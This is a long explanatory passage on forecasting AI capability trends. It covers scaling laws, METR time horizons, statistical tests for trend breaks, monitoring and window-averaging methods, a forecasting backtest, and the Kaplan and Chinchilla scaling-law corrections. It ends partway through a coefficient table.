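# Forecasting AI capability trends when past scaling relationships may shift

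## What forecasters extrapolate and why a trend can change

AI capability forecasters estimate what future AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most quantitative forecasts extrapolate from a relationship fitted to past models. Such a relationship can hold for years and then stop holding. When new models deviate from the trend, forecasters have to work out whether the pace of progress has really changed and, if so, why, because different causes lead to different forecasts.

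Forecasters extrapolate scaling laws and time trends. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. A time trend relates performance only to the date.

The error in a scaling law is the model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next piece of text; lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). If developers divide their compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the law reduces to something short:

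loss = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are numbers that researchers estimate from data. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the removable error, whatever the starting amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits curves of this form to small language models, with L₀ set at 1.9.

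Time trends are simpler to draw. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and forecasters extend that line into the future.

Loss says little about how useful a model is, so most capability forecasts extrapolate some other measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system has a 50% (or 80%) chance of completing. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the system's successes and failures. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can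 run unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies. The original paper found that the time horizon of frontier systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general capability, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy and stops distinguishing the best models, so the ECI puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and reports that the paper's capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. Steady gains in such a score therefore correspond approximately to steady doublings of the horizon.

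### Splitting a trend into its drivers

Models improve partly because developers use more compute to train them and partly because the methods get better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's did, algorithms have improved fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who doubles training compute and adopts the better methods has eight times the effective compute.

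Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms only through this product. A little calculus then gives

growth of log time horizon = b × (growth of log compute + growth of log algorithmic efficiency)

The coefficient b is the return on effective compute, meaning that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about b%. Counting growth in doublings per year makes the equation easy to use by hand.

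If, for illustration, compute doubles twice a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year (1.81 doublings), effective compute doubles 3.81 times a year. A seven-month doubling time for the horizon means 1.71 doublings a year, so b is 1.71 divided by 3.81, or about 0.45. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Case | Compute doublings a year | Algorithmic doublings a year | b | Doubling time of the horizon |
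|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 7 months |
| Compute growth halves | 1 | 1.81 | 0.45 | about 9.5 months |
| b rises | 2 | 1.81 | 0.79 | 4 months |
| Algorithms improve 25-fold a year | 2 | 4.64 | 0.45 | 4 months |

A forecaster who sees only that the doubling time has fallen to four months can't tell whether the cause is a higher return on effective compute or much faster algorithmic progress (the bottom two rows). The second row assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that algorithmic research depends on compute, in which case halving compute growth would eventually double the doubling time to 14 months.

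These inputs are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Whitfill and colleagues estimate b at about 0.454, but they derived the 3.5-fold figure by putting that estimate into this same equation and solving for algorithmic progress. Recovering 0.45 from 3.5 therefore checks the algebra but does not independently support either number. Their 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold a year. Compute growth is the best measured of the three quantities, and using Epoch AI's figure of fivefold a year in the example only lowers b to about 0.42.

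### Why a trend changes

The growth of one input can change while everything else stays the same. Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018. This can't continue indefinitely, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. On the current path, frontier developers will reach that length around 2027 (the 90% interval is 2025 to 2029). In the worked example, losing this contribution lengthens the doubling time from seven months to about eight. Developers could offset this slowdown by paying to train on more chips.

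A coefficient can also change. The return on effective compute, b, might fall as models grow, or a new training method might raise it. To test whether b is constant, Whitfill and colleagues plotted horizon against compute within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. Most of the horizons were estimated indirectly from benchmark scores. One common slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The Llama models all train on the same body of text, so the ratio of data to model size varies within that family. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, and the common slope then accounted for 95%. A version that let b decline with scale did slightly better, at 97%. With 30 data points, this is weak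 evidence either way, but it suggests that b changes slowly, if at all, as long as the recipe is fixed.

A new model design can change the exponent of a scaling trend. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widens because the two designs have different exponents, so anyone extrapolating from LSTMs just before the transformer arrived would have used an exponent that was about to go out of date. Most of the smaller refinements since 2017 that they tested left the exponent about the same. All the models tested were very small, with under 30 million parameters, so the size of the gap at realistic scales is itself an extrapolation.

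Sometimes a trend needs revising because the original fit was wrong, even though nothing about AI has changed. The standard example is the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced its mistaken exponents to small test models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a poorly chosen training schedule. In March, METR (2026) described a milder case, a modelling mistake whose correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. An error that affects one end of the data more than the other changes the trend's slope as well as its level.

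Finally, the way capability is measured can change. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated a number of models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no AI system had become more capable. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two old versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty, so what was being measured had also shifted a little.

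A measuring instrument can also distort a trend when nobody has changed the instrument. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a steady pace would appear to improve quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Any task suite also has an upper limit on the horizons it can measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues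 (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Slope changes and level shifts

Whatever its cause, a change in the trend can be either a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, or a level shift, which is a single jump after which the old rate resumes. In both cases, the date at which the fitted trend changes is called the breakpoint.

Over the long range, a one-time efficiency gain changes a forecast much less than a lasting change in the doubling time. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, once, and nothing else changes. Effective compute gains 3.3 doublings, which at a b of 0.45 adds 1.5 doublings to the time horizon, so every later milestone arrives about ten and a half months early. A 64-fold increase in the horizon takes six doublings, or 42 months at the old rate of one every seven months. The one-time gain shortens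 that to 31 or 32 months. If the doubling time instead falls to four months and stays there, the same increase takes 24 months, and the lead over the old trend grows with every further doubling.

A one-time gain can look like a lasting change in slope while it is under way, because developers rarely absorb a new method overnight. If the same tenfold gain is spread evenly over a year, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months until the year ends. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar argument. It accepts that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts that a slower pace will return once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

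Measurement errors can also affect a trend's level more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the task lengths are off by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, but the reanalysis lacked the data to test for it.

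### What each kind of relationship can show

A time trend uses the date as a proxy for compute, algorithms, the return on both, and the state of the test suite. These have all moved together for years, so the fit looks excellent but doesn't show which of them drives the trend. Ho and colleagues call their own forecast naive because it leaves out these drivers. They also reran it using only data available by September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The rerun slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, an error no one could have foreseen from the earlier data.

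A scaling law relates performance to compute, so it distinguishes a cut in spending from a change in the returns to compute. If developers cut their spending, new models arrive later but still fall on the old curve, whereas a change in returns moves them off it. The curve alone isn't enough to determine why a model falls off it, because better algorithms, a mistaken exponent and a change in the test data can all produce the same deviation.

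Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms to frontier progress, using a method much like that of Whitfill and colleagues. They measured the return on compute within families of models that share a recipe, and attributed the remaining frontier progress to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the family used. It is fivefold with the original LLaMA models, fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Separating compute from algorithms is the right way to think about a changed trend, but this method still measures their contributions crudely.

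Some forecasters prefer not to start from a trend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but argues that it fails for tasks that AI cannot yet do, because there is no trend to extend. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. He instead reasons from the difficulty of a task and the resources it should require, using the human brain as proof that some amount of resources is enough. He estimates that a human's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which frontier training runs had already passed. On this view, developers still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's.

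Erdil estimates when one will be found by assuming that the search could take anywhere between the compute the field has already spent, at most about 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a ceiling for evolution's own search, with every order of magnitude equally likely. He expects cumulative compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen remaining orders of magnitude and so gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says that 10% is probably too low. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and it is hard to see what evidence would correct that assumption from one year to the next. The thousandfold growth is itself a projection of compute, so a change in spending would upset this forecast as well.

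## Telling a change of trend from noise

When a few new models score above the old trend line, progress may have sped up, or the labs may have had a few good months by chance. Scores scatter around any trend because developers release models irregularly and benchmarks measure them imperfectly. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, and their methods apply to AI, but a shortage of data seriously limits them. If a new frontier model arrives every two months, then a year after the trend changes, a forecaster has only six data points from the new trend.

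### Testing for a break

The simplest test is one that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The forecaster names a date and checks whether two separate lines, one before the date and one after it, fit much better than a single line through everything. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out the calculation:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two lines. n is the number of data points, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and m is the number of coefficients in the two-line fit. If both level and slope may change, k is two and m is four. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster needs F to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

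With 20 models, an S₁ of 8 and an S₂ of 5, F is (3/2) ÷ (5/16), or 4.8. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so the forecaster concludes that the trend broke. The test assumes that the errors are independent, the scatter is about the same before and after the date, and the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data.

The last assumption usually fails, because people suspect a date when the points seem to bend there, and random scatter will produce an apparent bend somewhere. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the remedy to Richard Quandt, who proposed computing the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest value. The largest of many values tends to be high even when the trend hasn't changed, so the threshold for significance has to be raised. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change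 With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) supplied the theory for tests of this kind.

Andrews (2003), a correction under the same title, lists the thresholds. When one coefficient may change, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a single date and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the data. With a search, the estimated change therefore has to reach about 2.95 standard errors instead of 1.95, where a standard error is the typical amount by which noise throws an estimate off. When two coefficients may change, the threshold for a search is 11.72. The 20 models score 9.6 on this scale (k times F), so the break is significant only if the forecaster named the date in advance instead of finding it by searching.

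Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the data because estimates there rest on too few points. With 20 models, that rules out the latest three, which cover the six months of releases forecasters care about most. The test has little power near the end of the data anyway. It also finds too many breaks in small samples. When Hansen applied it to about 50 years of quarterly US GDP data, the standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, but simulating the test on data without a break raised this to 0.106. The standard theory also assumes that the explanatory variable has stable statistical properties over time, which a calendar date doesn't, so 2.95 is only a rough guide for a time trend.

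*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to several breaks and allowed for errors that correlate over time. The forecaster sets a minimum segment length, considers every way of cutting the series into segments, and keeps the cuts that give the smallest total squared error. This is quick, since a series of 20 models has at most 210 possible segments. A common shortcut is to find one break, hold it in place, and then look for the next. Casini and Perron report that this shortcut can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend, the model most AI forecasters use.

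### Monitoring as models arrive

Forecasters who follow AI tend to rerun their tests for a change of trend whenever a model comes out. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that anyone who reruns a one-off test with each new observation will eventually, with probability one, find a break that never happened.

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring tests for a change of trend each time a new model is released. The forecaster fits the trend to all the earlier models, predicts the new one's performance, divides the error by its expected size and adds the result to a running total. While the trend holds, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. After a speed-up, most errors are positive and the total climbs. The forecaster declares a break when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time, which keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole period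 at a chosen level.

*Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (Otto and Breitung, 2020) gives the classic boundary for a series of fixed length. At the 5% level, the total error after t of T forecasts, measured in units of the expected error size, must exceed 0.947 × √T × (1 + 2t/T). For 16 forecasts, the boundary reaches 11.4 at the end. If the trend changes after the eighth forecast and the earlier errors have cancelled out, the last eight errors must average 1.4 times their expected size, in the same direction, to cross the boundary by the final forecast. Chu and colleagues use a different boundary, which lets monitoring continue indefinitely.

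CUSUM is slow to detect a break because the errors from before it add only noise to the total. Otto and Breitung therefore start the sum from the newest observation and work backwards, which detects recent changes sooner. Both versions assume uncorrelated errors. A forecaster can correct for correlation but has to estimate it first, which can distort the test in small samples.

### How long a change takes to show

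Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four. The slope then rises by 0.107 doublings a month, from 0.143 to 0.25. Suppose also that a new model is released every two months and that its measured horizon is typically half a doubling above or below the trend. A model that the trend puts at ten hours might easily be measured at seven or fourteen.

The forecaster fits a line to the new models alone. The standard error of its slope is the noise divided by the square root of the summed squared distances between the release dates and their average. For six models released at months 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, the average is month 7 and the squared distances add up to 70. The standard error is 0.5 ÷ √70, or 0.060, so the slopes differ by about 1.8 standard errors. With eight models, also released two months apart, the sum is 168, the standard error falls to 0.039 and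 the difference rises to 2.8 standard errors.

These are averages, and actual results will vary by chance. The last two columns below give the approximate chance of passing the 5% threshold, which is 1.96 standard errors if the forecaster knew the date of the change in advance and about 2.95 if they searched the data for it.

| New models | Months since the break | Average difference in standard errors | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date searched for |
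|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 16% | 2% |
| 6 | 12 | 1.8 | 43% | 12% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.8 | 79% | 43% |
| 10 | 20 | 3.9 | 97% | 83% |

After 16 months on the new trend, the horizon is more than three times as long as the old trend predicted, but a forecaster who had to search for the date of the change would still miss it more than half the time.

The calculation makes a change of trend look easier to detect than it is, in part because it treats the old slope as known. If the forecaster has to estimate that slope from eight earlier models with the same spacing and noise, the eight-model result drops from 2.8 standard errors to 2.0. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but models that share a developer or base model probably share strengths and weaknesses, so eight of them provide less information than eight unrelated models.

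This test is strict in one respect, because it lets the new line start at any level. A forecaster who knew the old line exactly and could rule out a level shift would need only four models to reach 2.3 standard errors. But ruling out a level shift is risky, because a new training method could easily cause one. When Epoch AI searched for a speed-up in 2024, it ran simulated detection tests and compared eight candidate curves.

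### Penalties and drifting slopes

Some forecasters prefer to compare several descriptions of the trend and penalize each one for its complexity. One measure for this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or Schwarz criterion, which is n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n), where n is the number of observations, S the sum of squared errors and p the number of coefficients. A lower BIC is better. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) uses it to choose the number of breaks in its simulations.

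For the 20 models above, fitting two lines instead of one improves the BIC by 20 × ln(8/5), or 9.4 points. The second level, second slope and break date add a penalty of 3 × ln(20), or 9.0 points, so the two-line version is ahead by only 0.4, practically a tie. If the forecaster doesn't count the date as a coefficient, the penalty is only 6.0 and the two-line version is comfortably ahead. The BIC is also a large-sample approximation that, in this form, assumes independent errors. With so little data, the result depends on choices like these as much as on the models.

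All these methods assume that the trend holds steady and then changes on a particular date. The slope may instead drift, and a drifting-parameter model allows for this by letting it take a small random step each period. The forecaster tracks the slope with a Kalman filter, a procedure that repeats two operations. First, the forecaster widens the uncertainty around the current slope to allow for drift since the last update. Then the forecaster moves the estimate part of the way towards the new measurement:

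new slope = old slope + K × (measured slope − old slope), with K = U / (U + R)

U is the squared standard error of the old slope after widening it to allow for drift, and R is the squared standard error of the new measurement. The example here updates the slope once a year, whereas a full filter also tracks the level and updates with every model. Suppose the old slope of 0.143 has a standard error of 0.03, and the forecaster allows for a typical drift of 0.04 over the year, which widens the standard error to 0.05. The year's six models give a slope of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. K is then 0.41, the new slope is 0.187 and the doubling time is about 5.4 months. If the forecaster had allowed for no drift, K would be 0.2 and the doubling time 6.1 months.

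With a filter that lets the slope drift, the forecaster can revise the doubling time without deciding whether a break occurred. But the forecaster has to assume how fast the slope drifts, because a dozen data points are too few to determine it. The filter also usually assumes that drift is gradual and errors are roughly normal, so its estimate adjusts slowly after a sudden break. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its forecasts in a related way by filtering simulated futures against new data.

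### How much history to use

Pesaran and Timmermann show that even when a trend has changed, discarding all the data from before the break can make forecasts worse. The old data bias the estimate towards the old trend, but they also make it less noisy, and sometimes the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

In the seven-to-four example, the slope of the first four new models has a standard error of 0.112, slightly more than the change itself. A forecaster who kept the old slope would do about as well as one who used only the new models. After six new models, the standard error is 0.060, and the new slope is clearly a better estimate than the old one. Averaging the two slopes, with about three-quarters of the weight on the new one, would reduce the typical error further, to 0.052. But the best weight depends on the true size of the change, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate.

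Pesaran and Timmermann find that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the data have become noisier. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, 75 of them after the break, two methods that first estimated the break date used an average of 87 observations when the break was small, because they placed it too early, and 78 or 79 when it was larger. A method for calculating the best amount of older data to include generally did slightly worse than using only the data from after the estimated break, because it relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size. When the break was small, it was often best not to estimate its date at all.

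Pesaran and Timmermann suggest keeping at least two or three observations per coefficient, which means four to six models for a straight line. Hansen, reviewing this work, sees no good theory of forecasting after a break and recommends splitting the data at the estimated break date and adding some judgement.

### How forecast errors grow

The detection example assumed that a model's luck disappears with the next release, but some of it probably persists. If a lab finds a better method, its later models keep the benefit and other labs copy the method. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models technology costs as a random walk with drift. Each year's log cost equals last year's plus an average change and a random shock, so the shocks accumulate and never fade.

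To forecast, they start from the latest value and extend the average change over the last m steps. Their expected squared error at a horizon of τ steps, in units of the variance of a single step, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data removes it. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate of change, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The factor in front corrects for also having to estimate the variance, and it approaches 1 as m grows. The table gives the square root of the whole expression, which is the typical error as a multiple of one step's noise. If a step is two months, the last column is for forecasts two years ahead.

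| Past steps (m) | 1 step ahead | 6 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. From each past date, they made forecasts using the previous five yearly changes and compared them with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Allowing for a positive correlation between successive shocks closed most of the gap. A forecaster who assumes independent shocks will therefore report intervals that are too narrow.

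Errors also kept shrinking as the forecasts used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes that the main comparison covered. Some of these series contain clear breaks, yet long windows still gave smaller errors on average. So a forecaster with no particular reason to suspect a break should probably use all the data.

Accumulating shocks make a change much harder to detect. Suppose each model adds half a doubling of noise that carries over to all later models. The standard error of the slope then shrinks only with the square root of the number of models. After eight models, the seven-month and four-month trends differ by 1.2 standard errors, compared with 2.8 in the earlier calculation. Reaching 1.96 takes 21 models, or three and a half years. Real AI data probably fall between these two cases, because measurement error affects only one model's result, while better methods carry over to later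 models.

### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can also average forecasts from long and short windows instead of choosing one window. After a speed-up, the long-window forecast is steady but too low, while the short-window forecast is about right on average but noisy. Averaging them reduces the bias of the first and the noise of the second, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened.

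Pesaran and Pick's *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* calculates the effect of averaging forecasts from different estimation windows, for a random walk with drift and 100 observations. If the drift changes by one standard deviation of the noise ten observations before the end, averaging over every window of at least five observations lowers the squared error by 0.31 times the noise variance, compared with using all the data. If the drift has not changed, averaging raises the squared error by only 0.008 times the noise variance.

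They also compared averaging with a forecast that used only the data after the last break detected by the Bai–Perron method. Averaging was better for changes of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation and worse at a full standard deviation. In the example with accumulating shocks, the drift changes by 0.21 doublings per model against noise of 0.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations, which is within the range where averaging was better. AI series are much shorter than 100 observations, so the size of the gain may differ for them.

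Giving older data steadily less weight has a similar effect, and a simple drifting-parameter model does essentially the same thing. If each observation counts 95% as much as the next one, its weight halves after about 14 observations, compared with 69 at 99%. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, the choice of this percentage affected the results more than the timing of the break did.

### A backtest on AI models

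The most direct evidence on methods for forecasting AI comes from out-of-sample tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from a model's release date or training compute. It then either predicts the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve, or first predicts a general capability measure with a straight line and converts that into a benchmark score. The capability measure is either Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks.

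They ordered the models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. The table shows the typical error, where 0.1 is ten percentage points on a benchmark.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
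|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute whenever the method used an intermediate capability measure, but it was the worst single predictor when Pimpale and colleagues scored all the models instead of just the frontier ones. A small model and a large one can come out on the same day, so the date is informative only about the best models at the time.

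To forecast the performance of AI agents, they predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

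The backtest gives little support to forecasts that far ahead. Few models are ever at the frontier, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be luck, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Almost all the models also came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger and better initial training runs. Reasoning models were just appearing, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

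## The refitted scaling laws of 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers twice replaced the published coefficients of the language model scaling law, once after running new experiments and once after finding an error in the curve fitting.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text, so developers wanted to know the best balance between the two.

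*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters that the best N grows as compute^0.73 and the best D as compute^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that both should grow as about compute^0.5. The table shows how a developer who gets 100 times more compute should scale N and D under each law.

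| Law | Exponent for N | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 times more | 3.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 10 times more | 10 times more |

After a second hundredfold increase, the recommended models would differ in size by a factor of eight.

Developers had been following the first law. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher was about four times too big for its compute. To test this, they used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June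 2023. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022, without an increase in compute that could have alerted them.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their own equations could not both hold indefinitely. In one, loss falls as compute^−0.05. In the other, loss falls as D^−0.095 when the amount of data, D, is the bottleneck. Because D grows so slowly with compute in their results, the second equation allows loss to fall only as about compute^−0.03. With enough compute, the first equation therefore predicts a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this happens at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Gopher's training run came close, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With Chinchilla's exponent the conflict nearly disappears, because data growing as compute^0.5 allows loss to fall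 as compute^−0.048. The contradiction probably came from a wrong exponent and not from a limit on language models.

### Why the exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was biased partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, before the rate had come down, so those losses were too high.

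Later experiments contradict that guess, though it was reasonable. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) approximately reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two text datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
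| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The series starts above Kaplan's headline exponent of 0.73 because that figure includes a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed per update. The unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

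The largest correction concerns the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction and about 90% for the smallest. The next correction concerns warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to finish warmup, which made them appear to need more data than they did. The large fixed batch size also hurt small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length barely changed the exponent, and the final set-up reproduces Chinchilla's exponent with a constant learning rate.

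Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, from their count of N. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but about half of the total in a 20-million-parameter model. Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's equation to exclude embeddings and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. A power law fitted to the simulated data had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of Chinchilla's coefficients they used. So even if Chinchilla's law were exactly right, counting parameters and choosing model sizes as Kaplan did would produce an exponent close to Kaplan's.

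Pearce and Song explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 and do not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues start from the unadjusted figure, and their experiments used about a thousand times more compute. The two groups agree that learning-rate decay was not the cause. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older type of explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

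All of these faults are worst in small models and fade as models grow, which is why they distorted the exponent.

### The error in Chinchilla's own equation

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from their training curves gave 0.50. Training models of different sizes on the same budget, and fitting a parabola to find the best size, gave 0.49. They also fitted an equation to all the final losses:

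L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the same floor as L₀ in the compute-only law, A/N^α is the extra loss from finite model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The best N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which came to 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the equation. They didn't have the data, so they estimated it from a published chart, using the position of each dot for a model's size and compute and the dot's colour for its loss. They recovered 245 of more than 400 training runs. They excluded five whose models were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses, then refitted the equation to the other 240.

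| Coefficients | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
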